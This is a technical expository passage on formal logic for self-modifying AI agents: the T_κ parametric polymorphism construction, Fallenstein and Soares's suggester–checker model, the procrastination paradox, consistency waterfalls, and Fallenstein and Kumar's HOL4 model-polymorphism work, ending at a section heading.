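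The one-tick delay offsets the loss of one in the axiom. If the successor could act at time t, step 4 would give a guarantee only up to t+κ−1, one tick short of the deadline. Longer delays also work, because they push the successor's deadline further out. The clock must tick at least once between any two handovers, so for a machine that rewrites itself a thousand times a second, a tick can last no longer than a millisecond.

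This answers part of Fallenstein's worry that the proof was too closely tied to the rounds of the game. The argument only needs a quantity, such as ordinary time, that rises by at least one between the parent's decision and the successor's. The worry about expected utility remains, because the test still sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable without comparing how good they are.

Designers who have large values of κ in mind might want to rule out κ = 0 by adding κ > 0 to the agent's axioms. The enlarged theory is true whenever κ is at least 1, but its reflection axioms still refer to T_κ, which lacks the new axiom. A successor with the enlarged theory proves its theorems on the assumption that κ > 0. When the parent lowers κ to κ−1 in these theorems, it can use them only on the assumption that κ−1 > 0, and it has no proof that κ > 1. The handover fails at κ = 1, where the deadline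 is t+1 and the successor may already have acted. If the designers also make the reflection axioms refer to the enlarged theory, that theory trusts itself and proves κ > 0, so it is inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

### Handovers at time 10 and time 11

Suppose agent A builds agent B at time 10, and κ stands for 3. A's test requires the world to stay in the default state or a goal state up to time 10+κ = 13.

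B acts at time 11, and before acting it needs a T_κ proof that the world will stay in those states up to time 11+κ. With κ read as 3, B's theorem covers the time up to 14. A can use the theorem only with κ lowered to 2, so for A it covers the time up to 11+2, or 13, which is as far as A needs.

Suppose B's action at time 11 is to build agent C, which acts at time 12. B has to show that the world will stay in the permitted states up to time 11+κ. C's test has the deadline 12+κ, but B may rely on C's theorem only with κ lowered by one, so B gets a guarantee up to 12+(κ−1) = 11+κ. If κ is again read as 3, B needs a guarantee up to time 14 and gets one up to 12+2 = 14.

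B thus starts from κ, as A did. In the tower of theories, each agent handed over to one with a weaker theory, but here B has all of T_κ, and its theorems are true for every value of κ. The value 2 appears only when A uses B's theorem.

One can also follow A's guarantee down the line, to see what makes it true. A relies on B's theorem with κ read as 2. On that reading, B's theorem depends on C's theorem with κ read as 1, and C's depends on the theorem of the next agent, D, with κ read as 0. Here are the deadlines if each agent acts one tick after the last:

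| Agent | Acts at | Its own deadline | Deadline with κ read as 3 | Reading of κ behind A's guarantee | Deadline on that reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10+κ | 13 | 3 | 13 |
| B | 11 | 11+κ | 14 | 2 | 13 |
| C | 12 | 12+κ | 15 | 1 | 13 |
| D | 13 | 13+κ | 16 | 0 | 13 |

The last column stays at 13 because each handover moves the clock forward by one and lowers κ by one. With κ read as 0, D's theorem concerns only time 13, and D can check that moment without trusting whatever it builds. Whether D's successor causes a disaster at time 14 matters to A's theorem with κ read as 4, but not with κ read as 3.

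A uses the axiom once, for B. It does not go through this table, and it does not need to know that C and D will exist.

In his comments on *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, Soares described such an agent as building its successor even though, as far as it can tell, its line of successors may become inconsistent after step κ. It does so because its goal is only that the world be safe for at least κ steps. This indifference would be alarming in a machine with a known κ, but A cannot exploit it because A does not know when step κ falls. An action that leads to disaster at time 1,000,000 fails the test for large enough values of κ, so T_κ, which is sound, does not prove the action acceptable.

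### What an observer can conclude and the agent cannot

As with AIK, someone who accepts that T is true can conclude more from A's theorem than A can. The theorem is true with κ read as 3, and also with κ read as 990, which covers the time up to 1,000. A large enough κ covers any given later time, so the theorem A found at time 10 guarantees safety for the entire future, including the work of successors that nobody has designed yet.

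A cannot infer "safe for every number of steps" from "safe for κ steps". Ordinary logic allows this kind of inference for a constant that no axiom mentions. A proof about such a constant cannot depend on which number it stands for, so the theory also proves the statement for all numbers. The rule does not apply here because the reflection axioms of T_κ mention κ.

No cleverer proof will close the gap completely. Suppose an agent that acts on any valid proof it is shown could prove that all its actions will be harmless forever. Setting off a bomb five ticks later is harmful, so the agent could infer that T_κ does not prove this action acceptable. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so the agent would have shown that T_κ is consistent, which Gödel's theorem forbids. The agent therefore has to settle for κ steps, and its designers supply the rest of the argument from outside.

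Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claim that the construction allows an indefinite sequence of agents that all use the same theory, and that the theorems of this theory are true of the standard natural numbers. They present it as a technical result, and have doubts about how such an agent would treat other provers and what it would mean to believe in κ.

Another workaround in the same paper uses theories that, unlike T_κ, are not true. Soares calls it Marcello's waterfall, after Herreshoff. It uses an endless series of theories in which T_0 trusts T_1, T_1 trusts T_2 and so on, so the agents never run out of levels. Trusting upwards without restriction would be inconsistent, because T_0 could shift all its own proofs up by one level and end up trusting itself. Each theory therefore trusts the next only on the condition that a number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard system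 of set theory. Each theory can check this condition for any particular n. But T_0 can also prove that if the condition held for every n, T_0 would be inconsistent for the same reason as before, and it concludes that the condition must fail for some n. An agent with T_0 consequently believes that ZF is inconsistent. If ZF is in fact consistent, the waterfall's theories are consistent too, but an agent that uses them holds a false belief about the natural numbers.

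The drawback is that this approach restricts the agent's goals. Soares points out that the original form of parametric polymorphism requires splitting the goal into statements about individual time steps. Safety is easy to split this way, since "no disaster up to t+κ" is a series of such statements. When κ is 0, only the present moment needs checking.

Goals that an agent must achieve at some point behave differently. Suppose that an agent has to press a button, that its test is "the button has been pressed by time t+κ", and that it considers leaving the job to an identical successor at t+1. If κ is above 0, the usual argument justifies the delay. The successor either presses the button at t+1 or has a proof that someone will press it by t+1+κ, and lowering κ by one brings that deadline back to t+κ. If κ is 0, the test requires the button to have been pressed by time t, and it has not been.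 The agent cannot rule out κ = 0, so it has no proof that waiting is acceptable, and it presses the button at once. This prevents it from putting the job off forever, but it also cannot wait a minute for a good reason, even if an observer is sure that its successor would do the job. According to Soares, Fallenstein has a stronger version in which an agent can have the goal of doing something eventually and take a while to choose the deadline.

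*Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* tried to go further and let κ stand for an infinite ordinal, so that the agent itself could prove that its line of successors never ends. Soares objected that a descending chain of ordinals can be long but not infinite. The author at first defended the idea, arguing that nothing in the variant descends, but later added a note that the proof was wrong. The axiom of T_κ subtracts one from κ. This works for every natural number above 0, but the first infinite ordinal has no ordinal just before it, because there are always more finite numbers between it and any finite number. A theory that leaves κ unspecified cannot rule out that κ is such an ordinal, so it cannot replace κ by κ−1.

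## The Fallenstein–Soares analysis of proof-checked self-modification

The T_κ agents' test separates harmless actions from harmful ones but does not compare how good they are. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares analysed agents that compare actions by expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

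The setting comes from Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who put the agent's program inside its environment, where outside events can alter or destroy it. In the usual mathematical models of AI, such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the agent stands outside its environment and assumes that its future versions will exist and choose the best actions. An agent inside the environment has to establish that its future version, which is one more machine in the world, will behave well.

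### An untrusted suggester and a strict checker

Fallenstein and Soares simplify the problem to an agent that makes a single decision. The agent makes one observation o and chooses one action a, both from finite lists. The expected utility of choosing a after observing o is EU(o, a), a number between 0 and 1. The agent has a definition of EU in the language of set theory, but it never has to calculate the number. It may be able to prove that one action is at least as good as another without knowing the expected utility of either.

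The designers also supply a fallback policy f, which gives a default action f(o) for every observation. The agent then decides as follows:

1. A program called the suggester looks at o and proposes an action a together with a proof, or reports that it has found nothing.
2. A checker tests whether the proof is a valid proof, in a fixed theory T, of the target theorem EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).
3. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. Otherwise it takes the default action f(o).

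If T is sound, this agent's expected utility is never lower than that of the fallback policy, even if the suggester is careless or hostile. Such a suggester can waste opportunities, but it cannot get an action worse than the fallback past the checker. Fallenstein and Soares connect this with Ben Goertzel's aim of an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". A fallback such as "do nothing" is unlikely to destroy the world, and the designers can hope that the suggester will find something better.

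The guarantee is only as good as the definition of EU, which contains nearly everything the agent assumes about its environment. If the definition leaves out a danger, the agent can validly prove that a disastrous action is acceptable.

The agent also doesn't look for the best action. If the default is worth 0.40 and the suggester proposes an action worth 0.41, the agent takes the suggested action, even when another would be worth 0.90. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems that arise when an agent is part of its world, notes that the results on trusting a future self cover only limited decision procedures like this one, which aim to meet a threshold of acceptability.

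### The assumption that lets a rewrite through

One of the available actions may be to rewrite the agent's own code. The rewritten agent, the successor, will make an observation o' of its own and respond to it. Suppose that it has the same design as its parent, with a theory T', a suggester and a fallback policy f'. EU'(o', a') is the parent's estimate of what happens if the successor observes o' and takes action a'. To approve the rewrite, the parent needs a proof in T that rewriting is at least as good as its own default action. Three facts are enough:

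1. The value of the rewrite is an average over what may happen next. The rewrite may fail to produce a working successor, and this outcome has a value of its own. Otherwise the successor makes some observation o', and the value is that of the action it then takes.
2. If the successor always followed its fallback policy f', the rewrite would be at least as good as the parent's default action.
3. Whatever the successor observes, the action it takes is at least as good as the one f' would have chosen.

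For example, a parked delivery robot might consider installing a new route planner. The installation has a 10 per cent chance of breaking the robot, an outcome worth 0. There is a 60 per cent chance that the robot will find the road clear, where the new fallback is worth 0.5, and a 30 per cent chance that it will find the road blocked, where the new fallback is worth 0.2. With these fallback values, the installation is worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36. If staying parked is worth 0.35, the second fact holds. The third fact then ensures that the installation's real value is at least 0.36. On a blocked road the new planner might find a detour worth 0.4, which would raise the total to 0.42, but the robot can approve the installation without foreseeing the detour.

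The first two facts concern the environment, and Fallenstein and Soares assume that T can prove them. The third requires an argument about the successor's design. The successor's source code shows that, for each observation o', it takes an action a' other than the fallback f'(o') only if its checker has accepted a proof in T' that EU'(o', a') ≥ EU'(o', f'(o')). If it takes the fallback, the third fact holds trivially. Otherwise, the parent has to infer the inequality from the fact that T' proves it, which it can do if T contains the uniform reflection schema for T'.

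Since the lists of observations and actions are finite, a number can encode each pair of o' and a', and the schema covers the inequality. The condition for approving the rewrite is therefore that T trusts T'. The argument does not involve the successor's suggester, so the parent can approve a successor whose suggester is far more capable than its own.

By Löb's theorem, T cannot be the same theory as T' unless it is inconsistent. In the model, if T proved that its own proofs of the inequality were sound, it would prove the inequality for every observation and action. It would then prove that the new fallback is the worst possible policy, so any action would pass the successor's test. With the finite tower of theories, T can be one level above T', and the argument works until the levels run out.

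Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has an additional difficulty because its default is to carry on as it is, which includes searching for proofs. To establish the second fact, the parent would have to compare two fallback policies that themselves search for proofs, which raises the same problem again. Fallenstein and Soares avoid this by choosing fallbacks that involve no proof search, in the simplest case a table that lists an action for each observation. They described another obstacle in their May 2014 preprint. A Gödel machine cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If the theory is inconsistent, the machine might accept a worthless proof for an action that happens to be the best one possible. The machine therefore cannot prove that any alternative is strictly better than carrying on.

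### The button that nobody presses

The opposite danger is too much trust. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate it with an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. At each tick of the clock the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next tick. An agent that trusts its own reasoning can argue:

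1. Suppose that the agent does not press the button now.
2. At the next tick it will either press the button or have an argument that someone will press it later anyway.
3. Its arguments are reliable, so in both cases someone will press the button.
4. It is therefore acceptable not to press the button now.

So the agent waits. At the next tick nothing has changed, so the same argument applies and the agent waits again. No one ever presses the button, although at every tick the agent has an argument that someone will. Yudkowsky named this the procrastination paradox.

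The suggester and checker reproduce the argument exactly. Suppose the fallback is to press the button, which is worth 1, and waiting is worth whatever the same agent's next action is worth. To wait, the agent must prove that waiting is worth at least 1. If the successor presses the button, the value is 1. If the successor waits, its checker has accepted a proof that waiting is worth at least 1, and an agent that trusts its own theory concludes that it is. Both cases give the required result, so the checker accepts the proof and the agent waits.

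A commenter on the post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* attributed the mistake to a missing starting point. Each agent's claim rests on the next agent's claim, and the chain has no last agent to press the button. The mistake could not occur in a world with a known last tick, because the last agent would have no later agent to rely on.

An agent with a sound theory cannot delay forever, because it waits only if its theory proves that someone will press the button, and everything a sound theory proves is true. A theory that is consistent but not sound can's be relied on in this way. "Someone will press the button later" does not contradict any finite record of ticks at which nobody has pressed it, so such a theory can keep proving it while the agents keep waiting. Marcello's waterfall, the endless series of consistent theories with false theorems from the previous section,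 has this defect. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* (2015), which Abram Demski wrote up after a MIRI workshop, lists it as a solution to the Löbian obstacle that fails because of the procrastination paradox.

The paradox also arises without formal proofs. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* restates it with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how probable a program's outputs are, even when the program itself consults the device. Each agent in an endless line must press a button if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that a later agent will press it. If the probability is 1, the agent may do as it likes. If the probability that a given agent or a later one presses were below 1, the probability that a later agent presses would also be below 1. The given agent would then have to press, which would make the first probability 1, a contradiction.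 So at every point in the line, the oracle must give probability 1 to a press by someone from that point on. No agent then has to press, and the oracle can consistently give probability 1 to a press at some time and probability 0 to a press by each individual agent.

Another commenter found it hard to take the problem seriously, since putting off an action forever seems impossible in real life and many kinds of reasoning fail on infinite decision problems. Even a small risk changes the example. If there is a 1 per cent chance at each tick that something destroys the agent before it can act, and nobody else can press the button, waiting is worth at most 0.99 and pressing is worth 1. One reply was that a human sees at once that waiting will never get the button pressed, however many ticks lie ahead, so a model of reasoning that misses this is incomplete. The example is a good test of a theory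 of self-trust because an agent that fails it has a false belief about its own future, though we should not expect real machines to stall in exactly this way.

An agent that uses plain ZFC passes this test because it cannot prove that its successor's proofs are reliable. It therefore cannot prove that waiting is acceptable, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares thus describe the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox". They conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back. The agent must trust its successor enough to rewrite itself, but not so much that it can leave a task to an endless line of successors.

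### Where the published work names polymorphism

Fallenstein and Soares do not discuss T_κ, although it was already a year old and an obvious candidate for such a solution. Neither the preprint nor the published chapter mentions parametric or model polymorphism by name or uses an index like κ. The only partial solutions they contain are the finite tower and an infinite sequence of theories, each of which trusts the next for a limited class of statements. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced the preprint, likewise describes it as covering two problems of self-reference and some partial solutions.

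Soares later cited the 2014 chapter as peer-reviewed work on model polymorphism, but the chapter's text does not support this. He was responding to a reviewer who assessed the paper on the HOL4 work in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. The reviewer wrote that the idea had not previously appeared in peer-reviewed work. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied that it had been through peer review and that he and Fallenstein had presented it at an AGI conference.

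Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, cite a different source for model polymorphism, Fallenstein and Soares's 2015 MIRI technical report "Vingean Reflection: Reliable Reasoning for Self-Improving Agents". According to its abstract, which MIRI published in *New report* (2015), the report reviews work on agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. The abstract doesn't mention either form of polymorphism. The report is MIRI's own, so the citation does not contradict the reviewer.

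### T_κ and the button

The previous section treated κ = 0 and κ > 0 separately to show that a T_κ agent presses the button at once if its test is "someone presses the button by time t+κ". The soundness of T_κ gives a shorter proof. Every theorem of T_κ is true whichever natural number κ stands for, including 0. When κ is 0, the deadline is t, so if T_κ proves that an action meets the test, the action leads to a press by time t. An action that leaves the button for later therefore cannot pass.

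The agent cannot justify waiting even if the designers remove κ from the test. If the test is "someone presses the button eventually", the agent still needs a proof of κ > 0 before it can rely on the successor's proof. T_κ thus meets Fallenstein and Soares's requirement because it allows the handovers of the previous section and blocks the endless delay.

The same property makes the agent useless when a delay is necessary. Suppose the button is in another room and reaching it takes three ticks. No action available now leads to a press by time t, so no action passes the test, not even the first step towards the door. If the agent's default is to do nothing, it stays where it is.

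The designers could allow for the walk by changing the test to "someone presses the button by time t+5+κ". With κ read as 0, this gives the agent five ticks. It can hand control to a simple program that walks to the button and presses it, because it can work out what this program will do. But it still cannot hand control to a successor that will search for its own proofs on the way. Such a successor might find a proof that some other action is acceptable, and when κ is 0 the parent has no reason to believe that proof. The extra time therefore helps only with plans the parent can predict in full, but the construction was meant to let agents trust successors whose actions they cannot predict in full.

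IAFF-User-169 (2015), in *Relating Modal Polymorphism to PA with soundness*, asked how a theory with an added axiom κ > n would handle the procrastination paradox. One can work out the answer for the button. Suppose the parent has T_κ plus the axiom κ > 0, while its successor has only T_κ and the test "someone presses the button by time t+1+κ". The parent can skip the case κ = 0. The successor either presses the button at t+1 or has a proof that someone will press it by t+1+κ, and lowering κ by one turns this deadline into t+κ. The parent can therefore wait one tick, and the successor, which lacks the extra axiom, then presses at once.

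An agent with the axiom κ > 59 can wait sixty ticks in the same way if its successor has κ > 58, the next has κ > 57, and so on. The delay always ends, but each tick of waiting uses up one of the extra axioms, just as each rewrite uses up a level of the finite tower. So the designers have to decide in advance how much waiting the agent may need.

The safety and button examples indicate that the index κ suits goals of keeping something true at every step, but not goals that the agent may reach at any time it likes. A suitable claim becomes easier to meet as κ falls, and at κ = 0 requires only what the agent can check for itself. "No disaster happens up to time t+κ" is such a claim, because a smaller κ leaves fewer moments at which something can go wrong. "Someone presses the button by time t+κ" becomes harder to meet as κ falls, because the deadline moves closer.

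### Turning utility into claims about finite times

Expected utility seems to fall outside this division, since the value of an action may depend on the whole future. Fallenstein and Soares make it fit by discounting. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each tick, and each tick has a weight. The weights have a finite sum, such as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, so the distant future counts for very little.

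The target theorem then compares two infinite sums, the weighted rewards of the proposed action and those of the fallback. Fallenstein and Soares replace it with a claim about every finite time N:

the action's weighted rewards up to N, plus all the weight that remains after N, are at least the fallback's weighted rewards up to N.

The left side assumes that the action earns the highest possible reward at every tick after N, while the right side counts nothing for the fallback at those ticks. So if the action is at least as good as the fallback, the inequality holds at every N. Conversely, suppose the inequality holds at every N. As N grows, the total weight of the ticks after N shrinks towards zero and the two sides approach the full sums, so the action is at least as good as the fallback. The two forms of the target theorem are therefore equivalent.

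Take an action with a reward of 0 at tick 0 and 0.5 at every later tick, and a fallback with a reward of 0.4 at every tick. With the weights above, the action is worth 0.25 in total and the fallback 0.4. The comparison exposes the difference after three ticks:

| Last tick counted (N) | Action up to N, plus all remaining weight | Fallback up to N |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.3 |
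| 2 | 0.3125 | 0.35 |

A false claim of this kind fails at some finite N, and a calculation can find the failure. For the calculation to work, the rewards, the weights and the sum of the weights must be fractions that a program can compute. The published chapter also requires these computations to be primitive recursive, which means roughly that the program fixes the number of passes through each loop before entering it. The preprint required only that the values be computable.

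Discounting also changes the button problem. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 at every tick from the press onwards. Pressing at tick 0 is worth 1, pressing at tick 1 is worth 1/2, and never pressing is worth 0. Delaying forever is no longer as good as pressing at some unspecified time, and a sound theory cannot prove that waiting is as good as pressing at once. If the button is in another room, the agent cannot press it at once, but it can compare walking there with staying put.

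In the discussion of reflective oracles, Fallenstein suggested a similar restriction, under which sufficiently late actions can have only a small effect on utility. A commenter was unsure whether people would want this, because it implies that, for some time t, a wonderful civilisation that lasts t steps and then dies is almost as good as one that lasts forever. Designers who reject that implication cannot use discounting to make their goals fit the restriction.

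### A sequence in which each theory trusts the next

Claims about every finite time are useful because a consistent theory containing ordinary arithmetic cannot prove a false one. They are Π1 statements, which have the form "every number passes a certain check", where a program can carry out the check for any given number. If the theory proved a false Π1 statement, some number would fail the check, and the theory could also prove this by going through the calculation. It would then contradict itself. So if one theory proves that another is consistent, it can also prove every Π1 statement that the other proves.

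Fallenstein used this in a note on joint work with Paul Christiano from a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines theories S_0, S_1, S_2 and so on (the letter is T in the original). Each S_n consists of Peano arithmetic and one further axiom:

if n does not encode a ZFC proof of a contradiction, then S_(n+1) is consistent.

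As in Marcello's waterfall, each theory S_n makes its assertion on the condition that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. But S_n now asserts only that S_(n+1) is consistent, whereas the waterfall asserted that all of the next theory's theorems are true. If ZFC is consistent, no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in it. Each S_n can check this mechanically for its own n and conclude that S_(n+1) is consistent. An agent that uses S_7 can therefore approve a successor that uses S_8, which can approve one that uses S_9, and so on without end, because the numbers go up.

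The argument that all these theories are consistent first supposes, inside ZFC, that ZFC is inconsistent:

1. There is then a smallest number n that encodes a ZFC proof of a contradiction. For this n the condition in the axiom fails, so S_n proves nothing beyond Peano arithmetic.
2. S_(n−1) adds to Peano arithmetic only the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, S_(n−2) adds that this theory is consistent, and so on up to S_0. ZFC can prove that all these theories are consistent.
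3. ZFC therefore proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, S_0 is consistent. Put the other way round, it proves that if S_0 is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.
4. Now suppose that S_0 really is inconsistent. ZFC can verify this by checking the contradiction, so it proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent.

So if ZFC is consistent, S_0 is too. The consistency of the other theories follows by induction. If S_(n+1) were inconsistent, S_n could verify the contradiction. But S_n also proves that S_(n+1) is consistent, so S_n would be inconsistent too.

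The theories are also sound. The only axiom of S_n beyond arithmetic concerns the consistency of S_(n+1), and this axiom is true because S_(n+1) is consistent. In this respect the sequence improves on the waterfall, whose agents end up believing that ZF is inconsistent.

"The AI does not destroy the world" fits the sequence, provided that a program can check whether the world still exists at any given time. Fallenstein and Soares's discounted utilities also fit. "Someone presses the button eventually" does not fit, because no finite calculation can refute it. An agent that uses S_n has no grounds to accept this statement from its successor, so it does not delay pressing the button forever. Demski calls the sequence the "consistency waterfall" and lists it and model polymorphism as solutions that avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox.

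Trust in such a sequence can extend only so far. A theory is 2-consistent if it proves no false statement of the form "there is a number x such that every number y passes a certain check". *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) starts from the fact that no program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent.

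The button example shows why. Suppose each agent in an endless line has its own theory from such a sequence and presses the button exactly when its theory has no proof that a later agent will. "A later agent presses" then means that there is an agent x such that, for every number y, y does not encode a proof that would make x wait. This is a form that 2-consistency covers, so each theory can rely on the next theory's proofs that a later agent presses. By the procrastinating agent's argument, every theory proves that a later agent will press. Every agent therefore waits, which makes all these theorems false, so the theories are not 2-consistent.

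An agent that uses the sequence of theories S_n can accept its successor's proof that the world will be safe at every future time, while a T_κ agent can accept safety only up to κ, with κ lowered by one. But a T_κ agent can pass on statements of any logical form, whereas the sequence covers a narrower range. An agent that uses the sequence must also move from S_n to S_(n+1) even when it wants to change nothing else, and each new theory is weaker than the last, since S_(n+1) cannot prove its own consistency. Demski found this undesirable because the agent would want to rewrite itself every time it examined its own code. A T_κ agent uses the same theory as its successor and can approve itself unchanged. It could also use discounted utility, with t+κ as the last tick that counts, because the generous comparison becomes easier to pass as κ falls.

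## Model polymorphism in the HOL4 theorem prover

The arguments about K and κ described so far exist only on paper. Fallenstein's first one contained an error, and a program that checks every step of a proof would have rejected it. In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, developed a version of the idea in one such program, HOL4. According to MIRI, few people had tried to model a verification system inside itself, and Fallenstein thought that researchers who worked only on the mathematics might misjudge where the engineering difficulties were.

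### Two copies of the same logic

HOL is short for higher-order logic, a formal language whose variables can stand for functions and sets as well as single objects. Every expression has a type, such as "number", "truth value" or "function from numbers to numbers". HOL4 is one of several programs that check proofs in this language. A user states a theorem and guides the program through a proof, and HOL4 accepts the theorem only if every step follows the rules of the logic.

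The language is rich enough to describe HOL itself. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, Fallenstein and Kumar call the description "inner HOL" and the logic in which they write it "outer HOL". In outer HOL, x + 1 is a number, while its counterpart in inner HOL is data, a tree containing the name of an operation and the name of a variable. Proofs in inner HOL are also data, so outer HOL can express the statement "Inner HOL proves φ", which has the role that □φ had in arithmetic.

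To get from "inner HOL proves φ" to φ, outer HOL needs a model of inner HOL, which assigns a set of objects to each type and an object to each expression so that the axioms are true. A logic that has a model is consistent, so if outer HOL could prove that inner HOL has a model, it would prove its own axioms consistent, which Gödel's second theorem forbids. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore have to assume something that HOL cannot prove, namely that some type, which they call µ, has enough elements to serve as a universe of sets.

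The required size is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a notion from set theory. It is an infinite size that can't be reached by building up from smaller sets. Any smaller set has fewer subsets than this size, and combining fewer than this many smaller sets never reaches it. The set of natural numbers also meets both conditions, because a finite set has finitely many subsets and combining finitely many finite sets gives a finite set. The definition therefore also requires a strongly inaccessible cardinal to be larger than the set of natural numbers.

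Fallenstein and Kumar prove in HOL4 that if µ has such a size, its elements can stand for sets that obey the axioms a model of HOL requires. A smaller µ would also suffice, but they chose the stronger assumption because set theorists have long studied it, which gives more reason to believe that the formal definitions are right.

Outer HOL can then prove "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ" in two steps. Kumar and other colleagues had already shown in HOL4 that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar use µ to build a model in which the numbers, functions and defined terms in φ have exact counterparts, so φ has the same truth value inside the model as outside it. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in this model and therefore true.

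About 1,800 lines of code, with another 1,000 lines of supporting proofs, produce such a theorem automatically for any φ that does not mention µ. The sentence φ may be false. For example, "every number t satisfies t + 1 ≠ 1" fails when t is 0, but the software still produces the theorem that if inner HOL proves this sentence, then it is true. Since the sentence is false, the theorem shows that inner HOL does not prove it. The software also handles formulas with a number variable. This gives the uniform reflection schema as a series of theorems about inner HOL, each with a condition on the size of µ, so nobody has to add the schema to the logic as an axiom.

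### One cardinal for each step of trust

Suppose the first version of a program relies on this theorem to trust a second version. The second version's proofs may use only the ordinary axioms of HOL, not the assumption that µ is strongly inaccessible, which the first version needed. The second version therefore cannot justify trusting a third version in the same way.

The second version could try to include the assumption in the sentences it proves, by giving them the form "if a certain type is strongly inaccessible, then ψ". If the sentence is about µ, Fallenstein and Kumar's software returns a theorem with the condition that µ is smaller than µ, which is never true. If the sentence is about another type, ν, the theorem is usable, but it requires both ν and µ to be strongly inaccessible, with µ larger than ν. The second version can then assume one inaccessible cardinal, but the first has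 to assume two. For a third version to assume one, the second would have to assume two and the first three.

No better choice of sentence removes the difference, since by Löb's theorem a consistent logic cannot trust itself. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore count the cardinals. They define a condition on µ called LCA t, for "large-cardinal assumption", one number at a time:

- LCA 0 holds if µ is at least as large as the type of individuals, the infinite type that HOL has from the start.
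- LCA (t+1) holds if µ is strongly inaccessible and has a strictly smaller subset that satisfies LCA t.

LCA 2 requires µ to be strongly inaccessible and to contain a smaller strongly inaccessible set, which contains a still smaller set large enough to hold all the individuals. In general, LCA t is the assumption that there are t nested strongly inaccessible cardinals.

With these conditions one can rebuild the tower of theories from the first section, using cardinals as levels. If inner HOL proves that LCA 6 implies φ, then LCA 7 implies φ in outer HOL. But programs that used this rule would count down from 7 and stop. As he had done with K, Fallenstein avoids the countdown by leaving the number open. Let Safe t v be a statement about a number t and a program v. The reflection theorem that he and Kumar prove is:

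for every v: if inner HOL proves "for every t, LCA t implies Safe t v", then for every t, LCA (t+1) implies Safe t v.

The program v must come with a single proof that covers every t. The theorem then gives Safe t v for every t, but under a condition that requires one more cardinal than the condition in the proof.

The case t = 4 shows how the argument works. It assumes LCA 5, so µ is strongly inaccessible and has a smaller subset that satisfies LCA 4. Fallenstein and Kumar use µ to build a model of inner HOL in which this subset takes the place of µ and the variable t has the value 4, so LCA 4 is true in the model. The statement that LCA t implies Safe t v for every t is a theorem of inner HOL, and such theorems are true in every model, so Safe 4 v is true in this one. Because the model matches outer HOL, Safe 4 v is also true outside the model.

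This also avoids the mistake in Fallenstein's first proof, which confused a numeral with K−1. Here the sentence keeps its variable t, and the model assigns t the right value.

### An operating system that replaces itself

Fallenstein and Kumar illustrate the theorem with an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file, but may replace itself with a new version. A cautious designer could let the system install a new version only if there is a proof that it will leave the file alone until the next replacement, and only if the code that handles replacements is unchanged. The designer then needs to verify the proof checker and justify trust in its logic only once. But no update can improve the replacement code, for example by installing a faster proof checker.

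A more general system would accept any new version, with any replacement code, if someone proves that the whole version is safe. For this system, let Safe t v mean that version v and the later versions it permits leave the file alone through t updates. Safe 0 v concerns only what v does before its first update. Safe (t+1) v means that v leaves the file alone and installs only versions that are safe for t updates.

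Call the first version v0. It installs a version v only after checking a proof in inner HOL of the sentence

for every t, LCA t implies Safe t v.

The designers want to know how many updates v0 is safe for. They can start with small numbers.

When there are no updates (t = 0), the designers verify Safe 0 v0 by examining the code of v0, apart from its replacement mechanism. They do not have to trust any later proof, and they do not need an inaccessible cardinal.

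Suppose v0 makes one update (t = 1) and installs v1. There is then a proof in inner HOL that LCA t implies Safe t v1 for every t. The designers assume LCA 1 and apply the reflection theorem with t = 0, which gives Safe 0 v1. So v1 leaves the file alone, whatever program v1 is. Since v0 also behaves well, they conclude Safe 1 v0, on the assumption of one inaccessible cardinal.

For two updates (t = 2), the designers now assume LCA 2 and apply the theorem with t = 1. This gives Safe 1 v1, so v1 leaves the file alone and so does any v2 that it installs. Because v0 also behaves well, Safe 2 v0 follows. This result requires assuming two inaccessible cardinals.

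In the last case, the designers never look at v2, so the proof that came with v1 has to cover it. If v1 has the same replacement rule as v0, that proof can also use the reflection theorem, inside inner HOL. It can assume only LCA 1 there, because the designers' model of inner HOL has one fewer cardinal than they do. With LCA 1, the proof obtains Safe 0 v2, which is all that Safe 1 v1 requires of v2.

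The same steps work for every number, so the designers conclude "for every t, LCA t implies Safe t v0". The reflection theorem requires an extra cardinal, LCA (t+1) rather than LCA t, to give Safe t v1. But installing v1 is itself an update, so safety for t updates from v1 onwards means safety for t+1 updates from v0 onwards. The two changes cancel, and the number of cardinals equals the number of updates.

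Because of this cancellation, the designers' conclusion about v0 has exactly the form that v0 requires of its successors. If the designers can also carry out this reasoning in inner HOL, v0 will accept a copy of itself, or an improved version that keeps the same requirement. AIK accepted itself in Quirrell's game for the same reason.

### A different model for each number

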